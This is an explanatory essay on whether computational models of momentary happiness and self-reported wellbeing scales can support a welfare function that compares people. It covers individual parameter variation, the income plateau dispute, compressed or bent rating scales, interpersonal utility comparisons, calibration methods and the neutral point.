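In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 people, paying in euros and measuring happiness from 0 to 1. We can use their averages for a worked example, which were w₀ = 0.60, w₁ = 0.14, w₂ = 0.06, w₃ = 0.15 and γ = 0.81.

Suppose Ana has these weights and takes a certain €0.50 in the first trial. Her predicted happiness is 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.67. In the second trial she chooses a gamble that pays either €1 or nothing, so its expected value is €0.50. If she wins, the prediction error is +0.50, and the equation gives

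0.60 + (0.14 × 0.81 × 0.50) + (0.06 × 0.50) + (0.15 × 0.50) = 0.76

If she gets nothing, the prediction error is −0.50 and her predicted happiness is 0.61, which is lower than after the first trial even though she lost no money.

Expectations enter the equation twice. A high expectation raises Ana's happiness when she chooses a gamble, through w₂, but lowers it when the outcome arrives, because the prediction error is the outcome minus what she expected. Since w₃ is larger than w₂, high expectations reduce happiness on balance. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that warns passengers of a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay, then announces a one-hour delay. On their model, the two announcements together should leave the average passenger happier than no announcement. So someone who used the equation to maximise a welfare function could raise the predicted total by alarming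 people first, without improving anything else.

### How well the equation fits

When Rutledge and colleagues fitted the weights separately to each person in the scanner, the equation explained an average of 47 percent of the variation in each person's ratings, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. They then put a shorter version of the game in a smartphone app, where 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. In the Max Planck Society's *Equation to predict happiness*, a team member says "the same happiness equation applies" to thousands of players around the world.

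The form of the equation and its average weights held up across groups of players. The researchers divided the players into 92 groups of 200. The average weights on certain rewards, expected values and prediction errors were positive in every group, and the average weight was clearly larger for prediction errors than for expected values in all but one. But a group's average weight can be positive even if some members' weights are zero or negative. The app also collected only 12 ratings per game. An equation with five adjustable numbers would fit 12 ratings fairly well even if they were random, so we can learn much more from the app about averages than about any one player.

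In a harder test, Rutledge and colleagues used weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in their other experiments. The median r², the share of variation that the equation accounts for, was a little over 0.23, so most of the variation remained unexplained. That r² is about half the average fit with personal weights. Some of the drop would occur even if everyone had identical weights, because an equation fits best on the data used to choose its weights.

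People's weights varied widely in the replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues. The weight on prediction errors averaged 0.15 and the weight on certain rewards averaged 0.14, each with a standard deviation of 0.14. Part of this spread is noise, since 60 ratings can produce an extreme estimate by chance. The researchers therefore also used a method that pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, which gave the prediction-error weight a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Even with this method, a person one standard deviation above the mean would react about six times as strongly to the same surprise as a person one standard deviation below it.

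Two people can react equally to a reward at first but gain different amounts of happiness from it overall, because the feeling fades at different rates. If a reward adds w to happiness at once, it adds γw on the next trial, then γ²w, and so on, where γ is the forgetting factor. Over a long enough game, the total approaches w/(1 − γ), which is about 1.7w for a person with a forgetting factor of 0.4 and 5w for a person with 0.8. A welfare function that adds up happiness over time would count the same reward as three times as valuable to the second person.

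Vanhasbroeck and colleagues also tested whether the same form of equation fits everyone. They compared nine models for each person, with a penalty for extra parameters. The original equation did best for 26 percent of people. A simpler model with rewards but no separate role for expectations did best for 20 percent, and a model in which the effect of each kind of event fades at its own speed did best for 18 percent. Noise would make other models do best for some people even if everyone followed the original equation, so these results are weaker evidence for different forms than they appear.

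### What later experiments changed

In the gambling task, a surprising win is also a surprising amount of money. Blain and Rutledge separated the two in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020). Their 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won. These amounts varied at random, but participants had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win.

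People took the number of points into account when they chose a car, but their happiness depended much more on whether the car won and how surprising that was. When the better car stayed the same, a model using surprise about winning explained 50 percent of the variation in happiness, compared with 38 percent for a model using surprise about points. When the better car changed every 20 races, the figures were 44 and 39 percent. Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness reflects whatever a person has to learn in order to do well. A simpler explanation is that people like winning, since a model that counted only recent wins and losses fitted about as well overall as the best model that included expectations, though slightly worse when the better car stayed the same.

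Whichever explanation is right, the weight on money can't be fixed for each person, because it depends on the game. The same experiment gives some evidence that other parameters are characteristic of a person. People who reacted strongly to surprises in one version of the game tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.44), and their forgetting factors were also correlated across the two versions (0.41). These are moderate correlations between two very similar tasks with only a break between them.

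Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that participants' happiness also depended on what a partner received, and that unequal outcomes lowered average happiness whether the participant or the partner got more. In two experiments in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, a participant's own reward on the current trial accounted for 16 percent of the variation in happiness in one experiment and 20 percent in the other, while the partner's reward accounted for 5 and 6 percent.

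Researchers can account for a partner's rewards by adding terms to the equation, but other results are harder to fit. With any forgetting factor below 1, the equation gives the latest event the most weight, whereas *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* found that early events had the greatest influence on mood in its tasks. It proposes that people compare each outcome with the average of earlier ones, so the first events affect every later comparison. No choice of personal weights would turn the original equation into a model of this kind. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, add that mood changes how people perceive later rewards, while the equation only describes how rewards affect mood.

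### Averages that hide opposite patterns

Earlier studies found that depressed people's moods react to prediction errors about as strongly as anyone else's. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that depression and anxiety have opposite effects that were cancelling out, since many depressed people are also anxious. They used questionnaires to separate traits specific to depression, traits specific to anxiety, and the distress common to both.

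Among 1,026 people in three gambling experiments, those with higher depression-specific scores reacted less to prediction errors, and those with higher anxiety-specific scores reacted more. The anxiety effect is small, with a correlation probably between 0.02 and 0.14, and it was statistically significant in only one of the three experiments. Questionnaire scores like these therefore can't replace fitting the equation to each person.

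A dispute about income shows the same problem on a larger scale. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 survey responses from Americans, who answered yes-or-no questions about how they had felt the day before. According to *The Money Buffer Effect in China*, they found that people's evaluations of their lives kept improving with income, but their emotional well-being stopped rising at about $75,000 a year.

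In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. He used an app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement for high earners as for low earners.

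The two sides reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. They compared people at the same rank of happiness within each income group, rather than only the group averages. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. It rose steadily in the middle of the range, and among roughly the happiest 30 percent it rose faster above $100,000. They concluded that Kahneman and Deaton's questions could detect unhappiness but barely distinguished happy people from very happy ones, so the plateau among unhappy people looked like a plateau for everyone.

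Such curves can combine into a straight line, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that as income doubles and then doubles again, happiness goes from 40 to 46 and stays there in one group, and goes from 70 to 72 to 80 in another group of equal size. The average rises by 4 with each doubling, from 55 to 59 to 63, although neither group's happiness rises by the same amount each time.

The curve may also depend on which feelings researchers measure. *Income and Well-Being* reports that higher absolute income and higher income relative to other people's both go with less negative emotion, but only higher relative income goes with more positive emotion.

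### From groups to individuals

The joint reanalysis compares different people at different incomes. The least happy fifth of people on $200,000 are different people from the least happy fifth on $50,000. So the plateau doesn't show what would happen to an unhappy person who became richer, and the happiest group's steeper curve doesn't mean that a cheerful person would gain more happiness than an unhappy one from the same raise.

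*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* explains that results about groups apply to their members only under a condition called ergodicity. Roughly, every member must follow the same statistical process, and the process must stay the same over time. Typing does not meet this condition. People who type faster usually make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more.

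The psychologists Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus tested the condition in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018), using six datasets of repeated measurements of the same people. According to the summary in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, variation within individuals was up to four times as large as variation in groups. People who felt more fear than others also avoided more, but the connection was often different when the researchers followed one person at a time. It disappeared in one subgroup, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

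This is a serious problem for any attempt to infer a person's feelings from a population curve. The happiness equation partly avoids it, because researchers fit the equation to each person's ratings over time. But the problem remains when someone applies the average weights to a person whose ratings they haven't collected.

### People who feel no pain or little pleasure

A few people are born unable to feel pain. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006), James Cox and colleagues studied such children from three families in northern Pakistan. Neither copy of one of their genes produced a working version of a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. The children could feel touch, warmth and cold, but they had bitten their lips and tongues badly, and most had broken bones. The researchers first heard of the condition through a boy who put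 knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre, and who died in his early teens after jumping from a roof.

An equation with the same parameters for everyone would predict agony for the boy on the coals. Giving him a weight of zero for burns fixes the prediction, but if weights can take any value, the claim that everyone's feelings follow the same form of equation rules out very little. His case also shows how hedonism differs from the view that feelings are evidence of welfare. A hedonist would say that a burn harmed him only through its later effects on how he felt, while someone who treats feelings as evidence would say that his calm was bad evidence, because he couldn't feel the pain that would have warned him of injury.

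Anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel or look forward to pleasure, is common in depression. In *Anhedonia in Relation to Reward and Effort Learning in Young People*, participants who were less able to look forward to pleasure (anticipatory anhedonia) said they liked and wanted the rewards less. These included chocolate, pictures of puppies and money.

Depression could appear in the happiness equation as a lower baseline or as smaller weights, and Wang and colleagues found signs of both. People with more depressive symptoms had slightly lower baselines. Higher depression-specific scores went with weaker reactions, and those scores were most closely related to a questionnaire about anhedonia. The distinction matters for a welfare function because a low baseline reduces someone's total without changing how much a pleasant afternoon adds to it, whereas a small weight reduces what the afternoon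 adds. A rule that simply maximises the total across people would therefore give the afternoon to someone with a larger weight.

### Whether extreme feelings are far off the scale

Experiments with prizes of a few pounds can't show how well the equation predicts feelings as intense as agony or ecstasy. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that they happen often enough to matter for policy. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. They think the usual reading of a 0–10 scale assumes instead that the strongest feelings are at most ten times as intense as the mildest.

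In an online survey, people recalled their most and second most intense pains and pleasures, rated each from 0 to 10, and said how many times as intense the top one was. Among the 97 people left after likely bots were removed, the median ratio was 2 for both pain and pleasure. If every step down the scale also halved the intensity, about seven steps would cover a factor of 100.

More than 85 percent of people described a bigger ratio between two experiences than their own ratings implied. For example, someone might rate two pains 10 and 8, a ratio of 1.25, and still call the first twice as bad. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people space their ratings evenly up to about 8 and fit everything stronger into the rest of the scale. They also cite the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings on his own body and thought that each point on his scale meant ten times as much pain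 as the point below.

If they are right, adding up raw ratings can give the wrong priorities. Suppose one treatment takes one patient's pain from 10 to 8, and another takes three patients' pain from 5 to 3. On the raw scale, the second removes three times as much pain. Now suppose the distance from 8 to 10 is as large as the distance from 0 to 8, a possibility that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy want analysts to test. The first treatment then removes 8 units and the second only 6.

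The survey gives this hypothesis little support. When people say how many times worse something was, they tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above 1 is 2. The median could therefore come from the wording of the question. A ratio of 2 between the top two experiences also doesn't show that the same ratio continues down to the mildest.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations, in which a lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail, matched the answers better than a normal one. But they tried only these two distributions, and they rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. One person said their greatest pleasure was 99 times as intense as the next. On the rescaled range, the median answer of 2 falls at about 0.01, so a few exaggerations could create the long tail. The researchers acknowledge the risk of exaggeration and call the survey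 a pilot. They also left out some of the most extreme answers, although including them would have favoured their view. A compressed scale is still a serious possibility, since nobody has shown that the step from 9 to 10 is as small as the step from 2 to 3.

### What personal parameters keep and what they lose

The experiments are strong evidence against shared parameters. They support only a loose shared form, a baseline plus reactions to recent events that depend on what the person expected, and the details change with the task. A welfare function can still work by predicting each person's feelings with that person's own parameters and adding up the predictions as before.

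Sometimes it doesn't even need the individual weights. Let Kᵢ be the total happiness that person i gets from each euro, including the later moments in which the effect fades. If N people receive amounts xᵢ, the sum is

Σᵢ Kᵢxᵢ = N × (average K × average x + covariance of K and x)

If feelings respond in proportion to what people receive, the average K gives the right total when everyone receives the same amount, because the covariance is then zero. Suppose K is 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Chi, an average of 0.5. Giving each of them €1 adds 1.0, as the average predicts. But if the town gives €2 to only one of them, the average still predicts 1.0, while the true figure is 0.4 for Ana or 1.6 for Chi. The average therefore fails for decisions about who should benefit, which most policies involve.

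To make such decisions, the town would have to measure everyone, and it could not learn how Ana feels about parks from 60 ratings in a gambling game. It would also need to know what the weights mean. Chi's K might be four times Ana's because Chi feels four times as much, or because she moves the slider four times as far for the same feeling. The equation would fit her ratings equally well in either case.

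## Whether one person's scale can be matched to another's

Chi rated the festival five points above the park, and those five points decided the result. Suppose she spreads her answers more widely than her neighbours do, so that two of her points represent as much feeling as one of theirs. Halving the distance of each of her ratings from 5 turns her 3 into a 4 and her 8 into a 6.5, and the park wins by 17 to 16.5. If one of Chi's points is worth b of Ana's or Ben's, the festival gains 5b points on the park from her ratings and loses 3 from theirs, so it wins only when b is above 0.6.

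Shifting all of Chi's ratings up or down doesn't have this effect, because it changes both totals equally.

A scale's steps may also be unequal in size, which can change the result even if they are unequal in the same way for all three residents. Chi's climb from 3 to 8 covers five steps, while Ana loses the two steps between 5 and 7, and Ben loses the step between 5 and 6. Once matching gains and losses cancel, the festival brings a net gain of the steps from 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 7 to 8, and a net loss of one step from 5 to 6. So the park wins if the step from 5 to 6 is larger than those three steps together.

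### Which comparisons survive

What we can conclude from a set of ratings depends on how much we know about the scales behind them.

| What we know about the scales | What we can then work out |
|---|---|
| Each person's scale may have its own bend | Which option each person prefers |
| Everyone shares the same unknown bend | Each person's preferences, and who is better off than whom |
| Steps are equal for each person, but the zero and the unit may differ between people | Each person's preferences, and how one of their gains compares with another of their own |
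| Everyone shares a unit, but the zero may differ between people | Which option has the higher total for a fixed group |
| Everyone shares a unit and a neutral point | Which option has the higher total, even if the options include different numbers of people |

If the steps on the residents' scales are uneven in the same unknown way, for example, we still know that Chi is the worst-off person at the park, with a 3, and that nobody at the festival is below 5. A town that cared only about its worst-off resident could therefore choose the festival without knowing the size of the steps, but one that wanted to maximise the total would need the shared unit.

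The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can combine people's separate rankings of three or more options into a group ranking if it must respect unanimity, let no one person dictate the result, and rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this still holds if we also know the relative sizes of each person's own gains. Such a rule becomes possible if we can compare well-being between people.

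### Robbins's challenge

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that comparing one person's enjoyment with another's has no place in economic science. We can find out that Ana would pay more for the park than for the festival, and that the reverse is true of Chi. But Robbins thought that no observation could settle a dispute between them over whether Ana would enjoy the park more than Chi would enjoy the festival.

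He was criticizing the argument that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor increases total satisfaction. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, this criticism left economists with Pareto's unanimity rule, under which we can say that welfare has increased only if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. The rule cannot rank the park and the festival, because each leaves someone worse off than the other would.

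Mises Wire, an outlet that would itself ban comparisons of different people's happiness from welfare economics, notes that Robbins did not call them meaningless in his 1938 comment on the subject. There he recalled a Brahmin who heard Bentham's system explained and claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he thought their disagreement was ethical and that science could not resolve it.

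Bentham similarly worried that adding up different people's happiness was like adding "20 apples to 20 pears", in a passage that opens Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009). He still accepted the addition as a postulate because he thought political reasoning would come to a halt without it.

As the Happier Lives Institute recounts, economists came to use "utility" for preferences and more or less gave up measuring feelings until the 1970s.

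### Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that we have evidence about other people's feelings because people are similar. If two people have the same kind of body, upbringing and circumstances, and behave alike in every way we can observe, we have no reason to suppose that one of them secretly feels ten times as much. Scientists reject such hidden differences in other fields, and Harsanyi thought they should do the same for feelings. Where people differ, he thought we could imagine having their tastes and circumstances, then correct our guess about their feelings using what psychologists know about the causes of those tastes.

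This is a good answer to the Brahmin, who had no evidence for his factor of ten. It is less helpful with Ana and Chi, who do behave differently. Chi may feel more than Ana or may just move the happiness slider more freely. Both explanations assume a difference between the two people, and the principle doesn't settle which difference is simpler to assume.

In the same article, Harsanyi proved a theorem about why a welfare function should be a sum. Its conditions are:

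1. Each person ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes, and is consistent enough that we can give every outcome a number uᵢ and rank gambles by their average number.
2. The town's ranking of gambles has the same structure, with its own numbers U.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the town.

It follows that, for some fixed weights and a constant c,

U = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ + c

By the third condition, two gambles with the same numbers for every resident must be equally good for the town, so U can depend only on the residents' numbers. By the first two conditions, a coin toss between two options gets a number halfway between theirs, both for each resident and for the town. So if each resident's number for one option is halfway between their numbers for two others, the value of U must also be halfway between its values for those two. Only a weighted sum plus a constant meets this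 requirement. If the town also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one resident does and no resident prefers the other, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each uᵢ has an arbitrary unit, so doubling Chi's numbers and halving her weight leaves the sum unchanged. To get a particular total, we need the comparison between people that Robbins thought was unscientific.

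Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem's numbers represent choices between gambles, not welfare. If Chi demands very good odds before she risks losing a place at the festival, the reason may be caution rather than how much she would enjoy it. Peter Diamond questioned the second condition. If two people want one indivisible prize, a town might prefer tossing a coin to giving the prize to either of them, because a toss gives both a chance. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the toss can't be better than both of its possible outcomes.

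### The zero-one rule

One way to choose the units is to give everyone the same range. The zero-one rule assigns 0 to the bottom of each person's scale and 1 to the top, and places everything else proportionally between them.

If the park and the festival are the only options, each resident gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so the rule amounts to a vote and the park wins 2 to 1. Adding a car park, which Ana and Ben rate 0 and Chi rates 3, changes the festival's score to 5/7 for Ana, 5/6 for Ben and 1 for Chi, or about 2.55 in all. The park still has 2, so an option that nobody ranks first has changed the winner. We can avoid this by using the best and worst lives each person could have as the ends of the scale, but then the ratings depend on lives that nobody has lived.

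The philosopher Daniel Hausman discussed the zero-one rule in 1995 while arguing against the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. If someone's preferences have no top or bottom, there is an infinite distance above and below every option, so we can't say how well satisfied the person is. If they do have a top and a bottom, Hausman argued, the only correct way to compare people is by how far up their own range each has come, as the zero-one rule does. He thought the rule was unfair, and concluded that a view of welfare that allows no other comparison must be wrong. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman fails to show that the rule is the only option. She adds that if unfair comparisons were enough to refute a view of welfare, other plausible views would be refuted too.

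The rule looks unfair if we imagine measuring two people's feelings on a true common scale. Ana is easily contented, and her feelings run only from −1 to 1. Chi has a painful illness, and hers run from −50 to 10. Moving Chi from −50 to −20 covers half her range, and so does moving Ana from −1 to 0. The rule therefore treats these as equal improvements, which a hedonist would call a factual mistake because Chi's is thirty times as large as Ana's.

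A defender could say that the rule is meant to give people equal influence whatever they feel, not to measure their feelings. On that reading, it belongs with the weights w, and it has the advantage that nobody can claim most of a town's resources by having very intense feelings.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a version of the rule for this kind of reason. In his design, an AI system learns a model of every person, uses each model to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and tries to raise the average rating. He admits that adding different people's values has no rigorous basis, but argues that a powerful system that didn't combine them would make one person a dictator. He compares using the same limits for everyone to "one person, one vote", and expects that averaging over many people will also smooth out inconsistencies in how individuals assign values.

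Hibbard's limits are looser than the full zero-one rule because they cap each answer without stretching a person's answers to fill the range. Someone whose ratings all fall between 0.4 and 0.6 has a fifth as much influence on the choice as someone who uses both ends, so the problem with Chi's slider remains. Hibbard also passes the ratings through a curve that makes an improvement count for more when the person's rating is low. He chose this curve for fairness rather than deriving it from people's answers.

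### How far a bend can change the results

Most research on happiness averages people's ratings without adjusting them, and uses neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the zero-one rule. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this can't even show which of two groups is happier on average.

Bond and Lang start with surveys that offer three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Suppose everyone in one group chooses the middle answer, while half of another group chooses the top and half the bottom. If the answers are scored 3, 2 and 1, both groups average 2. But the divided group is happier on average if the step in happiness from the middle answer to the top is larger than the step from the bottom to the middle, and less happy if it is smaller. Bond and Lang point out that this problem arises even if everybody uses the answers in the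 same way.

Even when a statistical model assumes a bell curve of happiness behind people's answers, the ranking of two groups by average happiness can depend on the scale. Suppose one group's happiness has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The first group is happier on average on this scale. But the answers fit equally well if true happiness is the exponential of this number, which keeps everyone in the same order and stretches the top of the scale. The average is then exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the original mean and standard deviation. That gives 2.01 for the first group and 2.05 for the second, so the ranking reverses. The ranking holds under every rescaling that keeps people in the same order only if the two standard deviations are exactly equal.

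An empirical companion to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* tests nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and the claim that women's happiness has declined. None of them holds without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. Bending a scale doesn't change who is in the middle, so *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) observes that the reversals disappear if we read the same estimates as medians. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) develops a way to rank groups by median. Medians are enough for some questions, but they can't replace a total. The median rating is 6 for the park and 5 for the festival, so the park ranks higher however we bend the scale they share. It would still rank higher if the festival moved Chi from misery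 to ecstasy.

Another reply uses behaviour to test whether the steps are roughly equal. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used annual surveys from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, with a sample of about 700,000, to compare how satisfied people were with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital by the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, although often by very little. Each point lower on the scale went with a fairly constant increase in the chance of leaving, though the relationship curved somewhat, most clearly for separations in the UK.

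We'd expect a near-straight line if the steps were equal and the chance of leaving rose in proportion to dissatisfaction. But we could also get one if the relationship between dissatisfaction and leaving were curved and a bend in the scale cancelled out the curve. The main analysis compares each person's ratings with that person's own average, so we can't tell from it whether Chi's points are larger than Ana's.

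### How much people bend their scales

Bond and Lang allow any bend, including one that puts almost the whole range of happiness between 6 and 7. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, in a version revised in June 2026, ask how large a bend it takes to overturn a result and how large people's bends really are. They define

C = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest standard deviation the steps could have)

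With equal steps, C is 0. If a single step covers the entire scale, C is 1.

In an April 2026 survey, 1,127 people in the US and UK rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then placed a marker for each number on a line so that the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. The markers started in random positions, which would give an average C of about 0.3 if nobody moved them. Among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17 after corrections for low effort and for people who had meant to make the gaps equal. About 36 percent said they had wanted equal gaps.

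The task relies on people knowing how they used a scale a few minutes earlier. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore also had people rate their height from 0 to 10 and then give it in ordinary units. The average height of the people who chose each number shows how far apart the numbers are. C was 0.14 for height. For weight, it was 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.

They then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with 28,522 estimated effects. About 60 percent of these effects could change sign under some bend in the scale, but only about 25 percent could under a bend of realistic size. Realistic bends reversed almost none of the effects that the papers discussed and found statistically significant at the 5 percent level. So Bond and Lang are right that reversals are possible, but the direction of most headline findings looks safe.

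Effect sizes are much less stable. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that realistic bends in the scale can substantially change how much income would make up for being unemployed. A welfare function depends on such trade-offs because it has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

A small bend in the scale, shared by everyone, can erase the festival's lead over the park. The mildest shared bend that gives them equal totals makes the step from 5 to 6 worth 1.67, each of the three steps in the festival's favour worth 0.56, and every other step worth 1.11. Its C is 0.11, below the average in the slider survey. Bends of this size are common, but only those with roughly this shape would help the park, and many others would increase the festival's lead.

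### Questions with the same answer for everyone

Calibration requires finding each person's stretch, and one way to do this is to ask people about something other than their feelings. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the same images, for example how dark a circle was on a scale from 0 to 100. Since everyone sees the same circle, the researchers treat differences between people's answers as differences in how they use scales, apart from random error.

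Suppose most people rate a pale circle 40 and a darker one 65, while Chi rates them 30 and 80. Her two ratings differ by 50 points and theirs by 25, so she spreads her ratings twice as widely as they do. Dividing her ratings by two reduces her preference for the festival from 5 points to 2.5, and the park then has the higher overall score.

In the main survey, 3,358 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered 18 calibration questions. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a shifted and stretched version of everyone else's. The welfare function uses a and b on the assumption that people's answers differ in this way. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to report higher wellbeing, and people who spread out their answers to one set of questions also spread them out on the other. When Benjamin and colleagues assessed people again about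 seven weeks later, they estimated that nearly 90 percent of the variation between people in stretch persisted, compared with about half for shift.

The adjustment hardly changed the relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age, but it changed several results about anxiety. Allowing for random error and differences in scale use reduced the estimated variance in people's wellbeing by more than half. As a check, the researchers applied the same adjustment to 0-to-100 ratings of height, and the adjusted ratings matched people's actual heights more closely.

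This method is hard to apply to the town's three residents for two reasons. First, with so few calibration questions, the estimate for any one person is noisy and biased, so Benjamin and colleagues instead correct averages and other statistics for groups. Second, only about three fifths of the variation in scale use is shared across different kinds of question. The rest depends on what the question is about, so we can't learn from circles that Chi uses "10" more freely for happiness than for darkness.

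Researchers can ask about something closer to happiness by using anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people whose wellbeing everyone rates. But readers may fill in missing details from their own lives, and a more sympathetic reader may think the same person is worse off. Benjamin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the questions closest to feelings are also the most likely to be biased. The Unjournal's interim evaluation, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (November 2025), reports that two reviewers rated Benjamin and colleagues' work very highly, though one of them, Caspar Kaiser, asked for more diverse and reliable samples.

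Even perfect calibration questions would correct only for differences in how people report their feelings. If Chi uses scales exactly as Ana does, but Chi's "highest level possible" of happiness is far more intense than Ana's, their answers about the circles will not reveal that difference.

### Matching across the senses

Research on taste gives the clearest evidence that people can give the same rating and still feel different amounts. Some people can't taste a compound called PROP, most find it bitter, and supertasters find it extremely bitter. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*, the psychologist Linda Bartoshuk had supertasters and other people rate the sweetness of a cola. Both groups chose a point slightly above the middle of the scale. She then had them adjust a tone until it was as loud as the cola was sweet. Supertasters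 set it to 90 decibels and the others to 80. Since an extra 10 decibels makes a tone sound about twice as loud, the cola apparently tasted about twice as sweet to the supertasters.

The two groups gave the same rating because people judge "very strong" against their own experience of taste. Treating the labels as equal can make the person with the weaker sensation appear to have the stronger one. Suppose a ten-point scale covers 100 units of taste for a supertaster and 50 for someone else. If a sauce produces 60 units in the supertaster and 40 in the other person, the supertaster rates it 6 and the other person rates it 8. Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk (2006), in *Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation*, call this a reversal artifact. The zero-one rule would produce the same error because it gives both people's ranges the same length.

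Rescaling people's ratings can't make them comparable without an outside standard. *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals* (Bartoshuk, 2000) gives an example in which one person rates the sweetness of two sugars 4 and 8, another rates them 50 and 100, and a third rates them 0.3 and 0.6. If we multiply each person's numbers so that the sweeter sugar gets 25, all three have ratings of 12.5 and 25. But the person who used the smallest numbers may still have tasted the most intense sweetness.

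The method depends on choosing a standard that is unrelated to what researchers want to compare. In the 1970s, Bartoshuk and a student used salt as the standard to compare how bitter another compound was to people who could and couldn't taste it. Later experiments showed that salt tastes stronger to supertasters, so using it as the standard had made the difference look smaller than it was. Sound works better because taste and hearing are probably independent. But hearing varies too, and Bartoshuk doubts that researchers will ever find a standard that everyone perceives identically. If hearing varies independently of taste, the differences in hearing average out across a group, but they may still distort a comparison between one supertaster and one other person.

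Pain researchers also have difficulty matching one person's scale to another's. Bartoshuk argues that a woman who has given birth may have a wider scale than a man who hasn't, so that her 4 stands for more pain than his. Adding up hospital pain ratings would then undercount her pain.

She has suggested measuring happiness against a tone or the brightness of the sun. This would be worth trying, but it depends on the crucial assumption that people who feel happiness more intensely don't also hear sounds as louder, which is less secure than the equivalent assumption for taste. If Chi experiences everything twice as vividly as Ana, including the tone, both will set it to the same level. Matching one experience to another can't reveal a difference between people that affects all their experiences equally.

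A related approach is to change what the ends of the scale refer to. *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale* tested a scale for food whose ends are the strongest imaginable liking and disliking of any kind, not just of food. This allows fair comparisons between groups if their most extreme experiences have nothing to do with food. Two hundred people used this scale and 200 used a standard nine-point one, and both scales did about equally well at showing which foods the same person liked more. This approach doesn't work for a welfare function, which has to include every kind of pleasure and pain, so no experiences remain outside it to serve as the standard.

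### Finding the neutral point

When the number of people or the length of their lives can change, comparing totals requires a neutral point as well as a shared unit. Suppose a health service can either raise 100 people's ratings from 5 to 6 for a year or keep 20 people alive for a year at a rating of 6. The first option adds 100 points. The second adds 20 × (6 − n), where n is the neutral point, the rating at which feeling is neither good nor bad. Saving lives adds 120 points if n is 0, which makes it the better choice, but only 80 if n is 2 and 20 if n is 5. The neutral point also determines whether adding someone with a constant rating of 4 raises or lowers the total.

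The methods that look for a shared unit don't show where the neutral point between good and bad feeling is. A circle's darkness isn't good or bad, and a tone's loudness only goes up from silence, so neither has a comparable neutral point. Benjamin and colleagues' scale has labels only at its ends, "Lowest level possible" and "Highest level possible", so someone who feels neither good nor bad has to guess where to put the slider. Because the slider starts at 50, some people may treat 50 as neutral.

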